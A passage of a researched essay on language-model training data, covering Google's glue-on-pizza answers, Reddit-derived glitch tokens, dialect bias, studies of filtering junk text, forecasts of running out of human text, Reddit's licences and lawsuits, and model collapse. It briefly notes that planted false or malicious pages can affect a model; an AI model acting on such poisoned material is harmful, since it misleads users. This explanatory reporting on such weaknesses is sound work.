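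Google had an obvious interest in presenting this as a search problem, but later events support its explanation. Android Authority reported that AI Overviews recommended glue again the following month, referring to news articles about the original mistake. The articles were only weeks old, so the system must have found them by searching. It repeated the advice even though the articles were about how bad it was. On 12 June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described glue as a persistent recommendation.

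The failure occurred because the search gave too much prominence to an unsuitable page and the model misinterpreted it. A model trained without any Reddit text could have made the same mistake if the search had returned the same joke. It might even have been more likely to, since a model presumably learns to recognise forum humour from forum text, although nobody tested this on Google's system.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including limiting satire and humour, restricting the use of ordinary users' posts where they might give misleading advice, and no longer showing overviews for some nonsensical questions. These changes affected which pages reached the model and when the feature appeared, so they fit Google's diagnosis. Google also said that overviews broke its content policies for fewer than one in 7 million different queries. This figure covers harmful or obscene material, not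 ordinary factual mistakes, so it doesn't measure the answers' accuracy.

The journalist Katie Notopoulos made a pizza with glue in 2024 and ate it. By the end of 2025, she wrote in *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (Notopoulos, 2025) that the feature had improved a lot and that she now used it all the time. One user's experience is weak evidence about overall accuracy, but this particular mistake no longer seems to occur.

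### User names that became tokens

Reddit caused one strange failure in the models. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, found a set of strings that OpenAI's models could not repeat. When asked to repeat one, a model might produce a different word, break off its reply or respond with an insult.

*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, and several others to r/counting, a subreddit whose members post one whole number after another. They had nearly reached 5,000,000 after almost a decade, according to *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023). The strings were the user names of the most prolific counters, who appear on a leaderboard called the Hall of Counters. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that one of them, davidjl123,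 had 163,477 posts in the subreddit. GPT-4 read the first part of his name as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Many of the other strings came from online shops, computer-game logs and a Japanese mobile game rather than Reddit.

The cause is how developers make a tokenizer. They build it separately from the model, often from a smaller sample of text. GPT-2's method starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one, until the vocabulary reaches 50,257 tokens. A user name that occurs often enough in the sample becomes a token of its own.

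The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which pretraining adjusts as the token appears in the text. Suppose the tokenizer's sample includes the counting leaderboard, but the developers leave such pages out of the model's training data. The user name then has a token that never appears in training. Its embedding stays near its random starting values or shrinks towards zero, so the network receives an input it has not learned to interpret. Training also teaches the model never to output this token, so it can't repeat the name even when a user asks.

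How the names got into the sample for GPT-2's tokenizer remains uncertain, since WebText contained pages linked from Reddit, not Reddit comments. Commenters on Rumbelow and Watkins's post suggested that OpenAI had included comments and later filtered them out, or had picked up a copy of the leaderboard from the code-sharing site GitHub. Either is possible, because it doesn't take much text to create a token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens in the StarCoder2 model to a single document each, such as a file of solutions to the word game Wordle.

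Land and Bartolo also developed a general way to find such tokens. They selected the 2% of each vocabulary with the most suspicious embeddings, then tested those tokens with prompts that would make the model repeat any normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. The table shows some of their results for models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. They tested nearly 1,000 candidates from each of these vocabularies.

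| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Under-trained tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Same dataset as the model | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, different training data | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's tokenizer, different training data | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's tokenizer, different training data | 200 |

Models trained with a borrowed tokenizer on different text had many more of these tokens than the models the tokenizers were made for. This is what one would expect if the mismatch between tokenizer and training text is the main cause, but the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't controlled. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" tested as normal in GPT-2 but failed in GPT-J and Phi-2.

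GPT-2 still had trouble with pieces of other user names, for a slightly different reason. The tokenizer had to build the token " TheNitrome" before it could build " TheNitromeFan". After that, the shorter token rarely appeared in text on its own, but it stayed in the vocabulary.

These failures are weak evidence of the quality of Reddit's writing, because they came from training on too little text containing the names, not from learning something bad in that text. OpenAI changed its tokenizer for GPT-4o, and Land and Bartolo found that the new one had under-trained tokens of its own, some apparently from Chinese advertisements for lottery apps. They found such tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Ordinary users rarely type them, so the effect on everyday answers is probably small.

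### Reddit's users and the English language

Reddit's users are not representative of the United States, let alone the world. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about two thirds of American Reddit users were men, and nearly as many were under 30. The site's discussions are mostly in English. Critics have inferred that models built using Reddit must favour the interests and opinions of young American men.

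Reddit's users plausibly influence the opinions that models express, but this is an inference from who uses the site, and the way Reddit was used in training data weakens it. Reddit users chose the pages in WebText but mostly did not write them. They wrote the Reddit text in Dolma, but it was only about 3% of the total. Post-training can also change the opinions a model expresses. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without Reddit and compare the answers.

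The subjects GPT-2 handled well offer some informal evidence of what Reddit contributed. OpenAI reported that the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common in its data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do badly on highly technical ones. People probably shared a lot about the common subjects on Reddit in the 2010s, but those subjects were also popular on the rest of the web.

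The effect of the training text's language is much easier to measure. After removing pages in other languages, Radford and colleagues found only about 10 megabytes of French in WebText, or 0.025% of the text. They tested translation with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically compiled dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, where it could rely on its knowledge of English. The best system that also learned without translated examples scored 33.5.

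But Reddit was only partly responsible for this, since OpenAI had deliberately removed text in other languages. The Dolma team made the same choice for its web pages, and its language filter discarded 61.7% of the Common Crawl data. The team acknowledged that this reinforced the treatment of English as the default language. The web has a great deal of text in other languages, which developers can keep if they want it.

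Developers of the main commercial models kept some non-English text, but in 2024 their models still worked less well in many languages than in English. On OpenAI's translations of the MMLU exam, GPT-4o answered about 89% of the questions correctly in English and about 62% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 80% in Yoruba and about 90% in most of the other languages tested, so the gap has narrowed considerably, at least for exam questions. Translated exams don't test whether a model writes naturally in a language or knows about the places where people speak it, and they leave out most of the world's smaller languages.

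Dialects raise a different problem, because a model may understand a speaker and still treat them worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann and colleagues gave models equivalent statements in African American English and standard American English, then asked about the person who had made them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Training on human ratings had reduced the models' openly negative statements about Black people but not this hidden prejudice, and higher exam scores since then don't show that it has gone away.

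Nobody has traced these results to Reddit, and how training text is cleaned may matter as much as where it comes from. The Dolma team ran classifiers over its web pages and Reddit posts to remove hateful and obscene language. The team noted that earlier research had found such classifiers discriminate against minority groups. If a classifier mislabels a dialect as abusive, it removes writing that was already scarce in the data, leaving the model even less of it to learn from.

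## Whether low-quality text makes models worse

Developers discard most of the web before they train a model, partly because they expect bad text to make the model worse. Bad text could take up training time that would be better used on good text, or it could teach the model something harmful, such as a false statement or a habit of answering without reasoning. There is good evidence for the first effect, although more computing power can make up for much of the loss. There is less evidence for the second.

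Most of the evidence discussed here comes from four studies. Li and colleagues tested many filters while building DataComp-LM. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) mixed invented facts with junk and measured how many of the facts a model could store. The other two studies seem to contradict each other. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on popular tweets made finished assistants worse, whereas *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that models could eventually learn more from raw web text than from filtered text. The four studies used very different set-ups.

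| Study | Parameters | Text | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.4 to 7 billion | Web pages, 8 to 276 billion tokens in most runs | Test scores |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Under 1 billion | Invented biographies, seven-eighths of them junk | Facts stored |
| Mohri and colleagues | 15 million to 7 billion | Web pages, 0.67 to 10 billion tokens, repeated many times | Loss |
| Xing and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion, with one check at 70 billion | 1.22 million tokens of tweets, added after post-training | Test scores |

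### Choosing pages by example

Li's team varied only the training text, keeping the model and training procedure fixed. Their best quality filter was a simple classifier based on the words on a page and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages.

Half of the good examples in the best version were instructions with answers, mostly synthetic. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, and each paired a question with its highest-karma answer. The team used only questions that had at least three comments and a top answer with at least 5 karma.

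The table compares this choice with others for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. All the text first went through the same rule-based cleaning. The first score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing would score 0 and a perfect result 100. The second is for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Good examples used by the classifier | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
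|---|---|---|
| Instructions and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |

Selecting pages that resembled either Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 (the open imitation of OpenAI's WebText) lowered the model's average score below what it achieved with no classifier. Li and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to measure chance variation properly, so small differences in the table may mean little. But a source's good reputation was clearly a poor guide to which text would train the best model. Human judgments of quality were also of limited use in finding such text.

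The effect of adding reputable sources directly depended on the web text they were mixed with. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, mixing Wikipedia, books, papers, code and StackExchange with C4, a lightly cleaned web dataset, raised the average score from 23.7 to 25.9. Mixing the same sources with the team's own filtered pages lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9.

It is therefore unclear what a "quality" classifier selects. The best examples were mostly questions with answers, as are many of the tests. Mohri and colleagues cite *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Saada et al., 2025), which found that such classifiers may improve test scores without improving a model's predictions of high-quality text. The filter may partly favour pages that resemble tests. But leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain. When Li's team removed the overlaps with MMLU they could find in their training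 set, the model's score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

### How much computation a filter saves

When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 280 billion tokens, its MMLU score ranged from 35% to 44% depending only on the details of the classifier. With better training settings than those in the table, the best classifier raised the score after 138 billion tokens from 25.5%, which is no better than guessing, to 38.3%. Doubling the amount of filtered text raised it to 50.8%. Filtering and doubling each added about 13 points, so on this exam a good filter helped roughly as much as doubling the computing power used for training.

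Careful selection of training data can evidently replace a lot of computing power. The team's final model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens that included some code and mathematics, scored 64%. The smallest Llama 3 model scored 66%, but Meta used 6.6 times as much computation to train it.

The large supply of raw text in these experiments favoured strict filters. At every model size, the pool held about 57 times as many tokens as the team would use for training. A filter could discard 98% of the pool with little loss because enough good text remained for roughly one pass. A developer who has to repeat the good text dozens of times loses more by discarding the rest.

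### Facts among junk

Junk text could lower a model's test score by making it forget facts, reason less well or misread questions, and the score alone doesn't show which. To isolate the first effect, Allen-Zhu and Li invented people and gave each a short biography with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose the details at random, so a model could know them only by storing them.

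This makes it possible to calculate how much there is to store. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, and the employer determined the place of work. Apart from the name, one biography therefore contains

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters holds 100 million bits, or the details of roughly 2 million people.

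The researchers then made the training text eight times as long by adding biographies of people drawn from a second group of 100 million. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models' capacity for useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20. The model in the example would retain about 100,000 people instead of 2 million. The constant stream of new names and dates probably interfered with learning the useful ones. The junk biographies can't have filled up the model's memory, because most people in the second group never appeared in training.

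Repeating the useful facts more often reduced the damage. Compared with a run without junk in which each fact appeared 100 times, the amount the model stored was lower by a factor of 3 when each fact appeared 300 times, 1.5 at 600 appearances and 1.3 at 1,000. The model still stored less at 1,000 appearances, even though that run was 80 times as long as the one without junk.

The damage also depended on the kind of junk. When the extra seven-eighths repeated the details of only 1,000 people, the models stored as many useful facts as before. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold. With the token and 300 appearances of each useful biography, the models lost nothing compared with the junk-free run.

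Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same benefit by starting each page with its web domain, since a model could learn which domains are rich in facts. This would be easy, but it would probably help less than in the experiment, where the label separated useful from useless text perfectly. A domain like reddit.com contains careful explanations as well as jokes. Real junk also differs from useful text in style and subject, so the label may be less useful.

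### When unfiltered text wins

To create a shortage of text, Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the Common Crawl pool that Li's team had used, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. The rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier filtered dataset, kept 13%, and Li's full pipeline kept 2.1%. Mohri's team then trained models of different sizes on each version for as many passes as helped, and compared the lowest loss reached with each.

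For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the raw sample never looked likely to catch up with the loosely filtered versions. But from 330 million parameters upwards, the raw sample eventually beat all five filtered versions, going from the worst choice at low computing budgets to the best at high ones.

Part of the reason is that the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, roughly what someone reads in a year at two hours a day. A large model soon learns all it can from so little text. The raw sample contained a lot of low-quality text, but also useful material that the filters had removed.

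To test how much low-quality text a model could tolerate, the researchers added random strings such as "htb hqovl bwdws" or additional web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. In larger models, the gap between training with and without the added text closed, and the shuffled pages eventually helped. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better on a mix of normal text and twice as much shuffled text than on the normal text alone. A shuffled page still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

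The model trained on shuffled pages lost its advantage at the very beginning of a document, where there isn't yet enough text to tell whether the words are in order.

Mohri and colleagues explain the importance of size with a simplified linear model that has room to learn only r separate patterns. Each pattern has a strength σ, which depends on how common it is and how much it affects the output. If the patterns are numbered from strongest to weakest, and the inputs show which pattern applies, the lowest possible error is

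error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

Suppose, using invented figures, that a junk pattern adds 9 to the error if the model doesn't learn it, and two useful patterns add 4 and 1. A model with room for two patterns will learn the junk and the stronger useful pattern, because that reduces the error most. A model with room for three will learn them all, so the junk no longer displaces a useful pattern. Real language models are far more complicated, so this is only an analogy, but it fits the results.

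It also helps reconcile the study with Allen-Zhu and Li's. In their experiment, the junk looked exactly like the useful text, so a model could not tell them apart until the researchers added a label. Random strings, by contrast, are easy to recognise. In both studies, longer training made up for much of the damage.

### The computation this would take

Raw text produces a better model than filtered text only after a lot of training, and the amount of training needed grows faster than the supply of text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion before it did better with raw text than with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. The largest sample was 15 times the size of the smallest but required about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million parameters eventually did better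 with raw text on the smallest sample but not on the largest.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes through the text. Both extrapolations put the crossover near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give as the best estimate for the largest training runs, and about 26,000 times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, a tenth of the crossover level.

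The two methods agree, but they imply very different model sizes. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes through the pool. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters, about 60 times as many as Kimi K3. The whole pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample in the experiment, so the true figure could be very different.

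The projection also covers only RefinedWeb's rules, not the stricter pipeline that Li's team preferred, and it is for loss rather than test scores. If Saada and colleagues are right that a classifier can raise test scores without improving predictions of good text, a filtered dataset might keep its lead on tests for longer than the projection suggests. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limiting factor, as it was for every model of 2024.

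The study suggests that developers should filter less strictly as their computing power grows, which Goyal and colleagues had already argued in 2024 for models that link images and text. The study doesn't show that developers were wrong to filter in 2024. It also makes it less likely that low-quality text permanently limits what a model can learn, because a developer with enough computing power can make up for much of the harm with extra training.

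### Junk at the end of training

In all these experiments, researchers trained models from scratch on a mixture of good and bad text. Xing and colleagues instead took four finished assistants and continued training them on tweets. The junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison tweets had more than 100 tokens, and nobody had liked, shared or answered them. Each set held 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. The researchers then trained every model, including one that had received no tweets, on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

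The table shows how many questions the models answered correctly on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a test of school science, when asked to think step by step. The test is also known as ARC, but it is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.

| Model | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2% | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
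| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3% | 38.1% | 31.4% |

The best-known result is Llama's fall from 72.1% to 57.2%, but Llama was the most sensitive of the four models. The two larger Qwen models lost only about 4 points. The researchers also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the junk, and it scored 5 points lower when answering directly. They compared it only with the original model, so some of that loss may have come from the extra training itself.

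Extra training on ordinary text can do harm. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama on the same amount of C4 web text, it scored 66.6%, nearly the same as with randomly chosen tweets (66.8%). So more than half of its 20-point fall from the original score also occurred with web text that developers consider clean. On RULER, the test of long inputs, the tweets themselves seem to have caused most of the drop. Llama scored 93.9 originally and 90.3 after the web text, but 76.4 after random tweets and 71.0 after the popular ones.

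The model trained on popular tweets made most of its mistakes on the science test by skipping the reasoning that the prompt had asked for. In one analysis, 75% of its wrong answers contained no reasoning, compared with 30% for a model trained on short tweets regardless of popularity. Training on junk had apparently made the model reply briefly. That can't fully explain the lower scores, because Llama also lost about 6 points when it answered directly.

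The researchers tried to repair the damage with 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, but Llama remained about 17 points below its original score. They conclude that the damage is persistent. However, the repairs they tried were small compared with the post-training that a company gives its models, so a developer might be able to undo more of the damage.

The size of the training steps mattered too. With steps a tenth as large, the model trained on junk scored 46.3% when answering directly, close to its original 47.5%. With steps ten times as large, it scored 25.2%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions, and even training on the longer tweets lowered the score to 37.0%.

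Timing probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Mohri's results. The tweets amounted to less than a millionth of Llama 3's training text and would presumably have had little effect if scattered through pretraining. Here they came last, with nothing to dilute them. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini sort the tweets by content instead, pure junk reduced Llama's score to 67.7%. With one good tweet for every four bad ones, the score was 77.6%, about the same as with no tweets. Dilution helped less with the popular tweets, where the same proportion gave 64.1%.

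The study is therefore most relevant to developers who update a finished model with new text from social media. It is weak evidence about the models of 2024, whose developers mixed such text into a much larger body of writing.

### Popular tweets and popular answers

Popularity seems to have opposite effects in two of these studies. Li's best filter relied on answers that Reddit users had voted up, while Xing's group found that popular tweets were worse training data than ignored ones, even when they chose the tweets without regard to length. One difference is that Li's team used the Reddit answers mostly to find similar pages, rather than to train the model. Another is that voters on r/ExplainLikeImFive reward clear explanations, whereas the short, popular tweets were angrier and more negative than the long, ignored ones.

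Xing and colleagues warn against applying their results to other platforms, which they did not test. They note that Reddit has topic-based communities and threads that may contain longer arguments and explanations. The Reddit text in Dolma was even less like their junk text, because its shortest comments had about 125 tokens, more than the minimum for Xing's long tweets. Votes also partly determined which comments Dolma included, but nobody has tested whether votes on Reddit comments in general select text that is better for training or merely more entertaining.

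### False and toxic text

The junk in Mohri's experiments was mostly useless rather than false. A model can learn to ignore random strings, but it will learn a falsehood that enough pages repeat. More computing power doesn't help, because a larger model would learn the falsehood more thoroughly.

Mohri and colleagues briefly checked how common such pages are. They searched Common Crawl for keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio was similar in biology and genetics, and they found no contradicting pages in world religions.

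This is reassuring about textbook facts, but people have little reason to publish false claims about most exam questions. The check did not cover popular misconceptions, health rumours or conspiracy theories, which are more likely to fill many pages. Someone can also plant false or malicious pages, and research cited by Xing and colleagues indicates that even a small number can affect a model.

Toxic text is a different case, because a developer may want a model to recognise it without producing it. According to Mohri and colleagues' summary, Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, which make toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. If this holds for large models, developers who remove all hateful language before pretraining, as the Dolma team tried to do, may make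 toxic behaviour harder to control later.

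## Whether usable human text is running out

Filtering text strictly produces a better model for the same computation but leaves less text to train on. By 2024 some researchers expected developers to run short of usable human text within a few years. Developers could use up the available text, websites could stop them from collecting it, or machine-written text could crowd out human writing. Developers can often pay for access to text that a website restricts, but this doesn't increase the amount of text on the web.

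### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from a team mostly at Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

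Their own central estimate is 510 trillion, and they are 95% confident that the total is between 130 trillion and 2,100 trillion. They gave each input a range, and the range for the number of pages extends much further above its central value than below it.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for quality and repetition. They thought, based on earlier studies of filtering, that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making models much worse. Training on the same text several times could be equivalent to having three to five times as much text. If developers keep a fifth of the text and repetition multiplies its value by four, the effective stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 410 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give about 400 trillion in the paper and about 300 trillion in their summary of it, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

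The largest known training sets of early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 10 trillion becomes 400 trillion in a little over four years. The team also made a projection from computing power. By the usual rules of six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the recommended number of tokens for a budget of C operations is

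D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

By this formula, a training run would need 400 trillion tokens when it reached about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 1,300 times as many as Meta used for the largest Llama 3. Combining the two projections, the team expected developers to reach the limit in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

Developers would reach the limit sooner if they trained smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. They would use up the stock by 2027 with five times as many tokens per parameter, or by 2025 with 100 times as many. Meta used about ten times the recommended ratio for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but only about twice for the largest Llama 3 model.

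Finding more text doesn't delay the limit for long, because demand grows 2.4-fold a year. Doubling the stock adds less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Using all of it would add about a year and a half but gravely violate users' privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

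### Why the forecast moved

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) first forecast, in *Will we run out of ML data?*, that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The later date comes from two upward revisions to the estimate of usable text, not from the discovery of more web pages. The first forecast counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text raised it by another two to five times.

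The estimate could easily change again. Li's team got its best results by keeping only about 1.6% of its pool, far less than the 10% to 40% that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Applied to the whole indexed web, that share would leave about 8 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 30 trillion after four passes, or only twice what Meta used for Llama 3. The comparison is rough because Li's pool contained duplicates, so the pipeline kept a larger share of the unique text. But Mohri and colleagues also note that the 3.8 trillion tokens Li's team kept are too few, even with repetition, for a model with a trillion parameters, which by the usual rule needs 20 trillion. They also found that large models can learn from unfiltered text, which would make more of the web usable, but only with more computing power than anyone has yet.

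By September 2025 the forecast had changed little. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, still put the stock between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, and found that training sets had recently been growing 2.7-fold a year. It concluded that developers could use all public human text before 2030.

The few public figures roughly fit this trend. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's first Llama 3 models a year earlier. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest one in late 2026 would hold about 130 trillion tokens, above the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But some of Qwen3's training text was synthetic, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company has reached the limit.

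### Training on the same text repeatedly

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from text it has already seen. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on samples of C4. An 8.7-billion-parameter model made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained in one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

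They fitted a formula in which a token loses about a fifteenth of its value with each repetition. If U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, then

effective text = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times |
| 2 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
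| Unlimited | 16 times |

Four passes are therefore worth nearly as much as four times the text, but the next twelve add less than seven times the original amount. Even the formula's limit of 16 times the original text is optimistic. When the researchers trained models for 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through, which the formula doesn't predict.

Repeating training data matters most for languages with little text online. After filtering, a typical web dataset contains only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. With that much text, Muennighoff and colleagues could cut the loss by more than half using a larger model and many passes, but this took thousands of times as much computation as the usual recipe. The shortage that Epoch AI forecasts for the whole web already exists for these languages. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists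 medical, mathematical and high-quality programming text as acutely scarce.

Other kinds of text can fill part of the gap. When Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into English training text, they got the benefit of twice as many tokens, even on tests that involved no programming.

### Restrictions on crawlers

Estimates of the stock of human text assume that developers can collect any page a search engine can reach. In *Consent in Crisis* (July 2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked this assumption by examining the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. A robots.txt file tells crawlers which pages they may visit.

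Within a year, sites fully restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The sites updated most often were thus the most likely to restrict their text, so the restrictions remove a larger share of new text than of C4 as a whole.

But a restriction doesn't remove copies that developers already have, and robots.txt is only a request that a crawler can ignore. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law, forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In December 2025 the judge in Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI found that the publisher had not shown robots.txt instructions to be such a measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). A site can still try to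 enforce its terms as a contract, or put up a real barrier.

### Reddit's licences

Reddit has done both. In April 2023 it announced that it would charge heavy users of the programming interface that outside software had been using to collect posts in bulk. From July the price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. The Reddit text in Dolma ends in March 2023, the month before the announcement.

Reddit then began selling licences for AI training. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay about $60 million a year. In a filing that month for its stock market listing, Reddit valued its data licences at $203 million over two to three years. OpenAI signed an agreement with Reddit in May, but the companies didn't disclose the price. Fortune (2024) described technology companies as racing to secure such sources, including news articles.

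These sums are modest for the largest developers. They spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A university group can't pay $60 million a year for one website, so licensing is more likely to keep text from open research than from companies like OpenAI.

### Reddit's lawsuits

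Reddit has also sued companies that it says took its content without a licence. In June 2025 it accused Anthropic in a California state court of scraping posts to train Claude. Its claims included breach of contract and trespass, but not copyright infringement, since users hold the copyright in what they write. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copyright. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The ruling did not decide whether Anthropic had done anything wrong.

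The second suit, filed in New York in October 2025, concerns Reddit posts allegedly copied from Google's search results rather than from Reddit itself. Google may show the posts under its licence, but Reddit alleges that SerpApi and two other companies got round SearchGuard, Google's protection against automated collection, to copy them. Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, was a customer of SerpApi. Reddit (2025) says in its complaint that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told Perplexity to stop.

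SerpApi argues in its defence that Reddit doesn't own most of its users' posts and that the barrier belongs to Google (Weld, 2026, *Web Scraper Seeks Toss Of Reddit Copyright Claims*). Perplexity likewise says Reddit is trying to control public pages it doesn't own.

On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main DMCA claims proceed. He accepted that SearchGuard controls access to the posts, as the law requires, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). He dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, along with a claim under a different part of the law, which covers measures that limit what people do with a work once they have it. A conspiracy claim against the companies survived, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*.

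Google's own suit against SerpApi had failed shortly before, though the judge in that case allowed Google to refile. Engelmayer attributed the difference partly to the contracts. Google had said only in general terms that it held licences for the works it displays, whereas Reddit said its agreement with Google expressly prohibited some uses of its posts.

At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true, so Reddit still has to prove the allegations. The dispute is also at least partly about retrieval. A rise in citations shows that Perplexity uses Reddit posts in its answers, which it could do without training a model on them.

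But together with the Ziff Davis ruling, the decision gives websites a reason to replace requests with technical barriers and detailed licences. Masnick (2026) objects in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that such barriers are aimed at AI companies but also lock out everyone else.

### Model collapse

Even text that remains free to collect may no longer be human. In July 2024 Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round, the models deteriorated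 much less.

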